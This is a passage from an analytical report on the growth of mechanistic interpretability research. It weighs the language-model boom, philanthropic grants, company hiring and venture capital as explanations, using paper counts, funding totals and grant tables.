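All these baselines treat machine learning as one body of research, although interpretability researchers mostly study language models. Papers about language models multiplied much faster than papers in general. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025: the three that the tracker covers, the ACL's main conference and a computer vision conference. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 of these papers a year had a language-model keyword. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

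They also counted 13 papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Because both counts come from the same papers, the growth can be split into three parts.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth | Part of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 12,121 | 19,800 | 1.63-fold | 24% |
| Language-model papers per 100 accepted papers | 7.8 | 18.8 | 2.41-fold | 43% |
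| Mechanistic interpretability papers per 100 language-model papers | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.95-fold | 33% |
| Mechanistic interpretability papers | 13 | 100 | 7.7-fold | 100% |

The residual is the growth in mechanistic interpretability that remains after subtracting the measured effects of other causes. It is 76 per cent of the total after subtracting the growth of all accepted papers, but only 33 per cent after subtracting the growth of language-model papers. The residual is an upper limit on what increasing returns can explain, as long as the subtraction has not removed too much.

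Even the 33 per cent figure is fragile. It depends on a starting count of 13 papers, and if that count were 20, the figure would fall to 15 per cent. Starting in 2023 also makes it larger, because that leaves out the year in which language-model papers nearly tripled.

The result is very different when the count starts in 2022 and includes interpretability under any name. Khanbayov and Kurban report that papers with the keyword "interpretability" peaked at 4.4 times their 2022 level, while language-model papers reached at least 10.9 times theirs. Relative to language-model research, interpretability shrank by more than half while its mechanistic branch expanded. Some of that expansion may therefore be relabelling, which would leave even less growth for increasing returns to explain.

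Preprints allow a comparison over a longer period. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that interpretability preprints roughly doubled each year from 2022 to 2025. Contaldi (2026) estimated growth rates for arXiv's categories from January 2022 to November 2025. The last column shows how much of interpretability's logarithmic growth each baseline accounts for.

| Baseline | Growth per year | Part of interpretability's growth |
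|---|---|---|
| Papers outside computer science | 8% | 11% |
| All papers | 15% | 20% |
| Computer science | 24% | 31% |
| Computation and language | 44% | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 47% | 55% |

The residual ranges from 45 to 89 per cent, depending on the baseline. None of the baseline categories contains only language-model research, so a narrower baseline could reduce the residual further.

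Kostikova and colleagues collected papers from the four arXiv categories closest to language-model research and picked out those about language models with a list of 90 keywords, which they built by repeatedly comparing papers about language models with papers about other things. They found 5,726 matching preprints in 2022, 13,361 in 2023 and 27,700 in 2024. Language-model preprints grew 2.3-fold in 2023, while interpretability preprints grew only 1.5-fold. Both grew 2.1-fold in 2024. Over the first two years of the boom, interpretability therefore grew less than language-model research, and subtracting one from the other leaves a negative residual.

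Interpretability preprints then grew 2.6-fold in 2025. The count of language-model preprints ends in March of that year, with 8,688 in the first quarter, so the comparison requires an assumption about the remaining months. If that pace had continued, there would have been about 35,000 language-model preprints in 2025, and the growth of language-model research would account for 86 per cent of interpretability's growth since 2022. If the annual number had doubled again, as it did in 2024, the figure would be 110 per cent. On this evidence, the growth of language-model research could easily account for all the growth in interpretability preprints.

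Kostikova and colleagues used a language model to check the abstracts, and it classified about a fifth of the preprints matching the keyword list as not mentioning language models at all. The remaining matches' share of the collected preprints rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and early 2025, compared with 3.5-fold for all keyword matches. A stricter count of language-model papers would therefore leave even less of interpretability's growth unexplained.

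### Choosing between the baselines

A baseline of all machine learning is too low because it ignores interpretability's special connection to language models. Using language-model papers as the baseline instead can overstate the effect of the boom in at least two ways.

The first is that some of the growth in language-model research is also relabelling. A researcher who worked on summarising documents in 2020 and still does probably now uses a large language model and mentions it in the title. That adds a paper to the baseline without adding a researcher. Khanbayov and Kurban found that "pre-trained language models", an older keyword, peaked at the ACL in 2021 before the newer term replaced it. They merged such variants when counting across conferences, but merging keywords cannot remove papers by researchers who changed tools and kept working on the same problem.

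Language-model research and interpretability also share causes. Downloadable models helped both, for example, so subtracting language-model papers removes part of the effect of open weights. It also removes some increasing returns. If a larger community of language-model researchers produced better software that helped interpretability researchers get more done, the baseline would rise along with the field, and the residual would not include that benefit.

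There is an argument in the opposite direction as well. Subtraction assumes that when language-model research doubles, the boom makes interpretability double too. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that as models become larger and more consequential, the pressure to understand them grows. Interpretability might then grow more than in proportion to the boom. Let e be the percentage by which interpretability grows for each 1 per cent of growth in language-model research. The relation becomes

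ln(F₁/F₀) = e × ln(L₁/L₀) + r,

where L is the number of language-model papers and r is the residual. Ordinary subtraction sets e to 1. For the papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability", an e of about 1.5 would be enough to reduce the residual from 33 per cent to zero. Nobody has estimated e, and estimating it from the growth of interpretability itself would be circular.

Language-model papers still seem the better baseline for interpretability as a whole, because they are about the same models and often come from the same people. The growth of language-model research is enough to account for most of the growth in interpretability preprints, and perhaps all of it. Mechanistic interpretability more clearly outgrew language-model research, although a small starting count and relabelling both exaggerate the difference.

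### AI-written papers on both sides

It is tempting to remove AI-written papers from the field before comparing it with the baseline. But baselines contain AI-written papers too. Let a be the fraction of AI-written papers in the field and b the fraction in the baseline, each measured at the start (0) and end (1) of the period. The corrected share growth is

(s₁/s₀) × [(1 − a₁)/(1 − a₀)] ÷ [(1 − b₁)/(1 − b₀)].

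If AI writing spread equally through mechanistic interpretability and language-model research, the two corrections cancel and the raw growth in share needs no adjustment. Correcting only the interpretability figures makes the residual too small.

The error can be substantial. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used the detector Pangram on computer science preprints and found that, excluding review articles, the share classed as AI-written rose from 2.7 per cent in 2023 to 23.3 per cent in 2025. Removing a rise of that size from the field alone would cut its apparent growth by about a fifth. Mainstream conferences have the same problem as the workshop. In a retrospective on its review process, ICLR (2026) reports that it rejected every paper it confirmed had invented references, which partly explains an unusually high rate of rejection before review.

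Leaving out surplus solo papers, the workshop grew 4.6-fold. Comparing that figure with ICLR submissions without making the same correction to them makes general expansion appear to account for 66 per cent of the growth instead of 59 per cent. The extra seven points come entirely from correcting only one of the two venues.

Solo papers have also surged in fields unrelated to interpretability. Contaldi found that they rose by 70 per cent within a year in both mathematics and condensed-matter physics, and by 44 per cent in quantitative biology, even though that field's total output fell. Mathematics submissions outside computer science roughly doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, and about two thirds of the increase came from having more distinct authors. So the many new authors at the workshop in 2026 do not need an explanation specific to interpretability.

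The workshop probably needs a larger correction than ICLR because its submissions came later. Contaldi places a break in the growth of all preprints between December 2025 and February 2026, after companies released models that could carry out long research tasks with little supervision. ICLR received its 2026 submissions before then, and the workshop received its own afterwards. The workshop's correction may not need to be much larger, though, since Contaldi finds no such break in the artificial intelligence and language categories.

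### Other topics that shared the boom

If interpretability grew because language-model research did, other safety topics that depend on language models should have grown too. Three good comparisons are alignment training, which adjusts models to behave as people intend; red-teaming, which searches for inputs that make models misbehave; and safeguards, which defend against misuse and harmful outputs. The tracker lists 457 papers on alignment training, 286 on red-teaming and 199 on safeguards, compared with 657 on interpretability.

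These totals imply that the three topics together grew at least elevenfold between 2019–2022 and 2024–2026. Adversarial robustness was larger than any of them from 2020 to 2022, so they made up at most three quarters of the safety papers in those years. Even if they accounted for every safety paper in 2019 and 2023, they grew from at most 22 papers a year to at least 251. The minimum for interpretability is also about elevenfold. These minimums don't establish which grew faster, but they show that very rapid growth was common among topics that shared the boom. All safety research other than interpretability grew at least 17-fold.

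Some of this growth may come from how the tracker sorts papers. Its safety class concerns advanced models and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The class includes research on tricking a chatbot but might exclude the same kind of research on an image classifier. A shift to language models could therefore increase the count of safety papers even if researchers' interests stayed the same. This applies to interpretability as much as to the other topics, so it weakens the tracker's evidence for share growth more than the comparison between topics.

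Kostikova and colleagues sorted papers on the limitations of language models by topic and measured each topic's share of all language-model preprints. In 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, the share rose by 163 per cent for security risks, 102 per cent for alignment failures and 223 per cent for hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. Interpretability preprints grew more slowly that year than language-model preprints overall, and therefore more slowly than preprints on these neighbouring topics.

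It caught up later. The next table shows some of the fastest-growing topics of 2025 in the five-conference data of Khanbayov and Kurban.

| Keyword | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models (which also handle images or sound) | 12 | 67 | 5.6-fold |
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 4.6-fold |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (models that look up documents) | 22 | 97 | 4.4-fold |
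| Language-model agents | 12 | 51 | 4.3-fold |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 3.7-fold |
| Scaling laws (how performance changes with size and data) | 19 | 63 | 3.3-fold |

Khanbayov and Kurban selected these topics because they were growing quickly, so the table is weak evidence about the average language-model topic. It does show that a 3.7-fold rise in one year was not unique to interpretability. Older topics with a weaker connection to language models grew much less. Federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones, peaked at 2.1 times. The total number of accepted papers rose 2.3-fold.

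The pattern fits the language-model explanation, but other topics could also have had increasing returns. Researchers who build agents, for example, share software and benchmarks too. The comparison weakens the narrower claim that interpretability grew because of something unusual about interpretability. Supporting that claim would require the field to have grown faster than other topics that benefited from the same boom, and for most of the period it did not.

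### Whether the boom came first

Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.2 per cent in 2024. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, about one and a half to two years before the 2024 conferences. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that researchers take 1.4 to 5 years to publish on an idea after first meeting it. The gap here is towards the short end of that range, but many of the people publishing on safety already worked in machine learning and only had to change topic.

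The timing also fits, since language-model papers rose steeply in 2023, a year before the largest jump in safety's share. They were still rising in 2024, when papers with language-model keywords at ICLR went from 251 to 674. That 2.7-fold increase accounts for about three quarters of the logarithmic growth in safety papers between the two years, though the fraction is approximate because ICLR is only one of the tracker's three conferences. Downloadable models, sparse autoencoders and new jobs all arrived at around the same time, so the timing does not rule them out as explanations.

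A better test is an earlier period, when language models changed before the mechanistic community had begun to study them. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and within two years transformer models led the rankings on most standard language tasks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the models' success attracted wide interest in how they worked. Many researchers in the area had struggled to find an audience before the BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and the ACL added its interpretability track in 2020.

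The growth continued after that. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at two leading language conferences, ACL and EMNLP, in 2020 and 160 in 2023. This 78 per cent increase was the fastest of any track compared. The category includes studies of how models behave as well as what happens inside them. For 2023 it also includes an EMNLP track on language modelling, which may account for some of the increase.

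This episode supports the language-model account because a similar cause preceded a similar effect among different researchers. That effect cannot have come from productivity gains in the mechanistic community, which turned to language models only in 2021. The evidence is limited, though, because some of the interest predates transformers and NLP interpretability may have had increasing returns of its own.

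When the circuits researchers moved to language models in 2021, they too entered an area that was already growing. They were among the researchers from several fields who, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, moved to language after the success of GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020.

The account fits the most recent growth less well. In the first nine months of 2025, preprints in the computation and language category rose by 21 per cent compared with the same period of 2024, well below their average of 44 per cent a year since 2022. Interpretability preprints rose by 156 per cent over all of 2025. A delay could explain the difference, since someone who became interested in language models in 2023 and then retrained might well publish a first interpretability paper in 2025. But this explanation becomes less plausible with each further year that interpretability grows faster than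 language-model research.

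## Testing the effect of philanthropic grants

The language-model boom increased research on many topics at once, whereas a funder can choose to support just one. Funders worried about the risks of advanced AI began to support mechanistic interpretability when it had few publications and no workshop of its own. On this account, their money let people enter the field who would otherwise have done something else, and continued funding kept it growing without any need for increasing returns.

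Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its funding comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with about $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder.

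### The 2021 call and the grants that followed

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on AI alignment. Chris Olah wrote the call's section on interpretability, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. Olah argued that testing can catch only the safety problems people think to test for. Software engineers find unexpected faults by reading code, and Olah wanted researchers to be able to read neural networks the same way.

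The call required projects to translate a network's weights into algorithms a person could understand, using methods that worked on standard networks and might one day explain a whole one. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of all of it. These criteria are close to the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability", so the call favoured this agenda over interpretability in general. Explaining a whole network was still a long way off, since the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered contained about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a modern language model.

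Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists awards made in April 2022, totaling $14,459,002. It names 24 recipients, six of whom were funded for interpretability work. Four of the six worked at universities, including David Bau at Northeastern University. The page does not break down the total, but an equal split among the 24 would have given the six about $3.6 million combined.

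Open Philanthropy also made grants to individual groups. In November 2022 it gave Bau's group $562,128 to study large language models, and its *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* records another $1,095,017. Open Philanthropy supported Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, who study whether language models form internal models of their users. It also paid for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI and hire others to help. Its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* records a grant to Atticus Geiger's group for research, teaching materials and mentoring.

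| Recipient | Total | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau, first grant for language models | $562,128 | 2 years | $281,000 |
| Bau, second grant for language models | $1,095,017 | 2 years | $548,000 |
| Wattenberg and Viégas | $1,000,000 | 2 years | $500,000 |
| Geiger | $737,000 | 2 years | $369,000 |
| Belrose | $2,642,273 | 4 years | $661,000 |

Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* lists a smaller grant of $230,000 for methods that apply to any kind of model, and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* lists $100,000 for designing a more interpretable kind of network. Neither project is clearly mechanistic. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists $116,072 for Sam Marks to start a postdoc in Bau's laboratory in September 2023. These eight grants total about $6.5 million, or roughly $10 million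 with an equal share of the 2022 awards. Both totals are minimums, since other grants with less obvious titles may also have paid for interpretability.

The cost of Marks's post gives a rough idea of how many researchers such sums could support. If the post lasted a year, and Bau's second grant and the grants to Harvard, Geiger and Belrose all ran at the same time, these grants would have paid for about 18 similar posts. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2024 had nearly 140 different first authors, so 18 researchers would have been a noticeable part of the field. By 2026 there were about 700, and 18 would have been less than 3 per cent of them.

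### Falling grants and a growing field

If grants drove the field's growth, that growth should have slowed when grants fell. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by topic, based mostly on the grants' titles. Grants for evaluations, which test what models can do, made up about two thirds of the 2024 total. The table excludes these grants and shows the rest alongside the number of interpretability preprints each year.

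| Year | Technical safety grants other than evaluations | Interpretability preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | 81 |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | 125 |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | 257 |

Grants fell by 83 per cent while preprints tripled. The fall is exaggerated, because Open Philanthropy had not published all of its 2024 grants when the analysis was done. The analysis found $28 million for technical safety that year, including evaluations, but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million. Even if all of the missing $18 million went to technical work other than evaluations, grants for that work would have totalled only about $27 million, less than half the 2022 figure.

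A delay between award and spending does not remove the problem either. If recipients spent each grant evenly over the year of the award and the year after, their spending fell from about $53 million in 2023 to $35 million in 2024, even using the higher figure for 2024, while the number of preprints doubled. Research takes time to write up, so some of the 2024 preprints probably came from grants made in 2022, but it is hard to see how shrinking grants could have made the field grow faster each year. The totals leave out training programmes, which Open Philanthropy funded from a separate budget.

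Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, attributed the low level of giving mainly to a shortage of staff able to assess grants. A foundation's hiring problem has little to do with how promising interpretability is, so the fall in giving is close to an experiment in which someone cuts the grants and observes the effect on the field. The experiment is imperfect because Favaloro also said that Open Philanthropy had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. The decline also covers technical safety as a whole, so interpretability grants may have fallen less.

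### The 2025 call

Giving recovered in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas. Five involved studying a model's internals: finding features, monitoring internal activity, building toy models, creating benchmarks and applying interpretability. An equal split would have given these five about $9.5 million.

The call gave a less favorable view of the field than Olah's had. It said that real-world applications were limited so far and that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals. It also asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach. This call therefore does not explain why sparse autoencoders were so popular by early 2025.

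The money soon exceeded the original $40 million. According to Coefficient Giving's letter, its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly because of the call. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives larger totals because it includes security and training: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. None of these totals separates interpretability from other safety research.

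Some of the largest sums went to AI safety work other than mechanistic interpretability. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the funder's biggest AI safety grant, which pays for alignment theory and experiments. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, lists $1.1 million to Redwood Research from the 2025 call, for work with outside researchers on technical safety. A billion dollars for AI safety could therefore include a lot of money for mechanistic interpretability or very little.

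This money also came too late to explain most of the 2.6-fold rise in preprints in 2025. Applications closed on 15 April that year, four months before the deadline for the second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and few projects could have won a grant, hired people and written a paper by then. The grants could have contributed to the 801 workshop submissions of May 2026, and the annual growth rate of submissions nearly doubled after the 2025 workshop. But AI coding agents and AI-written papers arrived over the same months and could also have contributed. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, after the 2026 workshop's deadline.

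### What the acknowledgements show

Authors usually thank their funders, so acknowledgements offer a more direct test. The conference-paper tracker searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Of these papers, 120 credited Open Philanthropy and 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often credited philanthropic funder.

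Open Philanthropy was therefore far ahead of other philanthropic funders, but its 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the total. About 600 papers over the whole period had a confirmed link to any tracked organisation or funder. The share with such a link fell from roughly a third before 2026 to 16 per cent (150 of 954) in 2026. The share in 2019 was higher still, at 5 of 9, but nine papers are too few to establish a trend.

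The search misses some links because it looks only for a fixed list of names, and only on the first page and at the beginning of the acknowledgements. The tracker's creators estimate that it misses about 10 per cent of affiliations with organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure from 150 papers to about 167, or 17.5 per cent of the total. The share would have stayed at its 2019 level only if the search had missed about 380 papers. The list also includes companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so philanthropy supported fewer than 150 of the confirmed papers. All these figures describe AI safety research as a whole, and interpretability may differ.

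The falling share of papers with a link suggests that grants helped to start the field's growth more than they sustained it. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with a link rose by 145, while the number without one rose by 800. If funders had kept paying for most of the newcomers, the share should have stayed about the same.

Grants could still have caused the rest indirectly if the researchers they supported attracted others. To account for all 945 added papers, the 145 would have had to set off a chain in which every ten papers led to between eight and nine more. Such very strong feedback would need its own cause, either increasing returns or a bandwagon.

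### Effects that acknowledgements miss

Acknowledgements understate the effect of grants because people seldom thank the funder of a course they took years earlier. Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* records a grant for an online course on Udemy, with free videos on YouTube. A student who learned from those videos and then wrote a paper at a university would be counted as having no link to a safety funder.

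Philanthropic grants probably had their largest indirect effect through training programmes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. Recent cohorts have had around 100, according to Coefficient Giving's letter, which also cites the programme's own report that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says that graduates of MATS and similar programmes have contributed to interpretability.

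The tracker captures part of this effect. It counts a paper as linked if the authors mention MATS, and it lists MATS as the leading organisation behind 48 papers, more than any other organisation. But it misses papers by fellows who move to a university and stop mentioning the programme. It can miss the effect of grants that pay a salary for the same reason, since a later paper may name only the employer.

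The effects of small software grants are even harder to trace. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes two grants that Manifund made in July 2023. One gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which became a provider of open-source interpretability tools. The other gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, who used it to release SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders. Manifund reports that mechanistic interpretability researchers now use both projects' tools widely. It chose these examples as successes while raising money for more grants, so they don't indicate what an average grant achieves, but they do show how a very small grant could benefit many researchers besides its recipient.

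Grants for shared software also make it harder to separate the effect of philanthropy from increasing returns. Manifund paid for Bloom's time, and other researchers then got more done because the library existed. Without the grant, the library might have been later and worse, or might not have existed at all, but it would have done little for the field if other researchers hadn't used it. Crediting the whole effect to philanthropy would therefore remove some increasing returns from the residual.

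### How far money moves scientists

Grants make a field larger only if they bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how readily scientists change topic for money. The NIH sometimes invites proposals on a topic it chooses, so scientists who respond can be compared with those who do not. The American Council on Science and Health puts a typical grant under these calls at $2–3 million over four years, or $500,000–750,000 a year.

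Myers found that even a modest shift in a scientist's topic, of one standard deviation, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). How similar a grant call is to a scientist's earlier research matters much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) compares a scientist in the top 1 per cent for similarity with one at the 80th percentile. The effect of similarity on the chance of applying is about 100 times larger for the first.

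At that price, none of the interpretability grants in the table would have moved even one established scientist by one standard deviation. The largest paid $661,000 a year. If the $40 million from the 2025 call had gone into two-year grants, it would have paid for about 20 such moves, or roughly one for each research area. On these figures, Open Philanthropy's grants mostly let people do more of the work they were already doing or wanted to do.

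Changing topic is probably easier in interpretability than in medicine, though. A biologist may have to replace equipment, staff and years of specialised knowledge, whereas a machine-learning researcher needs little that is new. The language-model boom also made the change easier, because somebody who spent 2023 training language models was already close to the topic of the 2025 call, even if their work in 2019 had been far from it. Open Philanthropy said in the call that many researchers had switched to safety research in recent years and done useful work.

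Money also has more influence at the start of a career, when researchers have less to give up. Grants like the one for Marks's post can add a researcher to the field without drawing an established one from another field. His post cost about a tenth of what Myers's estimate implies it would take to shift an established scientist's research slightly for one year. This is a good reason to think that Open Philanthropy's spending on training enlarged the field more than its grants to professors did.

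Myers also found that calls on chosen topics attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may have outweighed the calls' extra cost. A few excellent recruits can matter a great deal to a small field through their discoveries and the students they train, so the grants may have shaped mechanistic interpretability more than one would expect from the number of people they brought in.

### Whether funders followed the field

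Grants and growth can be correlated even if the grants have no effect. Suppose a funder supports one good proposal in ten. If the language-model boom doubles the number of good proposals, the number of grants doubles too, even though the field would have grown just as much without them.

Even in 2021, Open Philanthropy was following an existing research agenda. Researchers at OpenAI had begun the Circuits thread 19 months before the call for proposals, and Olah used the thread's results as examples of what applicants should do. NLP researchers had been studying the internals of language models for even longer.

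The later increase in giving was partly a response to progress in AI. Coefficient Giving wrote in its letter that more capable models had made safety experiments easier by early 2025, so that shortages of money and talent had become the main obstacles to technical progress. Other funders came later. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a call from the foundation Schmidt Sciences for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million under the heading of AI interpretability. The deadline was 26 May 2026, after the workshop had received its 801 submissions.

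Grants to Timaeus, a group that studies how a network's internal structure develops during training, were both a cause and a result of its work. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* describes how Timaeus began as a six-month project with $143,000 from Manifund's donors in August 2023 and received $455,000 from another funder, SFF, that autumn. Coefficient Giving's grants of $2 million and $1.5 million came only in 2025. The early money may well have decided whether Timaeus existed, while the much larger later grants went to a group that had already shown what it could do. An analysis that compared dollars with papers would therefore wrongly give most of the credit to the later grants.

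*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) claims that grantmakers have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. This is plausible for the early years, but grantmakers know much more about the people they funded than about those they turned away. Following applicants who narrowly missed a grant or a training place would provide better evidence. If most of them still went into interpretability, the successful applicants would probably have done so without support. There would be many people to follow, since MATS turns away more than nine in ten of its applicants.

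## Testing the effect of company hiring and investment

AI companies paid people to do mechanistic interpretability before philanthropists did, starting with the OpenAI researchers behind the Circuits thread. Anthropic then published much of the work that other researchers took up, including its 2023 sparse autoencoder result. According to this explanation, the field grew because companies set the topics for other researchers by hiring teams and publishing high-profile results.

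Company money could have made the field grow through jobs, through results that outsiders copied, or through venture capital for start-ups. If jobs mattered most, many newcomers should be company employees. Copying would bring in students and academics whom no company paid, working on whatever the companies had just made famous. Venture capital can explain only recent growth, since Goodfire, the field's most prominent start-up, was founded in 2024.

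### Jobs at the companies

Author lists give a rough idea of how large the companies' teams are, and so does the September 2025 headcount of AI safety organisations.

| Company | Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2020 | 6 | Authors of *Zoom In* |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 | Technical safety staff on all topics |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 27 | Authors of a paper on circuit tracing |
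| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 | Technical safety staff, all classed as interpretability |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 | Technical safety staff on all topics |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 8 | Authors of a post on the team's new direction |
| Goodfire | September 2025 | 29 | All staff |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight authors, which is probably a minimum for the size of Google DeepMind's team because the list omits colleagues who did not help write the post. Anthropic's 27 could be too high or too low, since a long author list can include visitors and omit staff. OpenAI's 15 safety staff in 2025 are at best an upper limit on the number working on interpretability.

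Companies employ a large part of the full-time workforce. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. If Anthropic employs 27 to 40 of them, Google DeepMind 8 and Goodfire 29, the three companies together employ 64 to 77, or between about a third and three quarters of the total. But most people who write interpretability papers do not work full-time on interpretability at these companies. The 2026 workshop had about 700 different first authors, so even if all 77 had been among them, they would have made up only 11 per cent.

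Conference papers show the same thing for safety research as a whole. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose text the conference-paper tracker searched, 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Some papers have authors from more than one of these companies, so the three companies account for at most 232 papers, or 10 per cent. Anthropic's figure is a poor measure of its place in interpretability, because the tracker counts only conference papers and Anthropic published its best-known results on its own website.

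Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. On the other 65, its researchers contributed, often as mentors, to projects led by people elsewhere. A company salary can therefore help people outside the company publish, which a count of employees doesn't measure.

Hiring also moves people around within the field. Bilal Chughtai worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, when he co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) in January. By December he was a co-author of the Google DeepMind post. So was Callum McDougall, who had co-written Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper earlier that year. A hire like this adds nobody to the field unless a newcomer takes the old job. It may still raise output if the company offers more computing power or better colleagues.

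### Results that outsiders copied

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of outsiders taking up a company's topic. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of a very small language model into thousands of features, most of which people could interpret.

Other groups quickly took up sparse autoencoders after Anthropic's paper. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them. By May 2024, seven months after Anthropic's paper, Apollo Research (2024) had published an improved way to train them. This was one of three interpretability papers from Apollo's first year. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy was calling sparse autoencoders the most widely studied approach. The yearly count of preprints, whose search terms include "sparse autoencoder", grew fastest in 2024 and 2025.

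The timing fits the copying account, but Anthropic was not the only source of the idea. Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors outside the company posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's paper. NLP researchers had used sparse coding for a similar purpose since 2018. The method would probably have spread without Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly and to fewer people. Cunningham was later one of the 27 authors of the circuit-tracing paper, so outside researchers also influenced Anthropic.

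Whether this was increasing returns or a bandwagon depends on whether the people who copied the method got more done because of it.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that their team had hoped sparse autoencoders would give an interpretable version of any activity inside a model. Six months after Anthropic's paper, they had learned little about whether this was possible. They had improved their scores on the standard measure of quality, which compares how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the model's activity with how few features it uses. But they could not tell how much a better score mattered, because no autoencoder was perfect and nobody knew how much error was tolerable.

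The team learned more from practical tasks. Classifiers built on a few interpretable features were predicted to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They did help find things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it can recall facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

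This is one team's judgement, but the team had spent a year on the method and had good reason to want it to work. It suggests that researchers entered the topic faster than its usefulness warranted, which looks more like a bandwagon than increasing returns. The effort still had some value, since a well-documented disappointing result can save others a year of work.

Circuit tracing, which maps how features inside a model combine to produce its output, is a second case of copying and looks more productive. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tried Anthropic's method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. This is a good way to check whether a new method can be trusted, and the result is useful to anyone who might use the method. Researchers from different companies have also written about it together. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which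 Shallow Review lists, has Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire among its authors.

### Venture capital and Goodfire

Goodfire builds tools for inspecting and altering models, and raised $207 million in its first three funding rounds.

| Date | Round | Amount | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
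| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures (lead), Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital (lead), Eric Schmidt |

Longterm Wiki describes Goodfire's Series A as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* said the money would pay for research and for Ember, a platform that gives customers access to a model's internal features. The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

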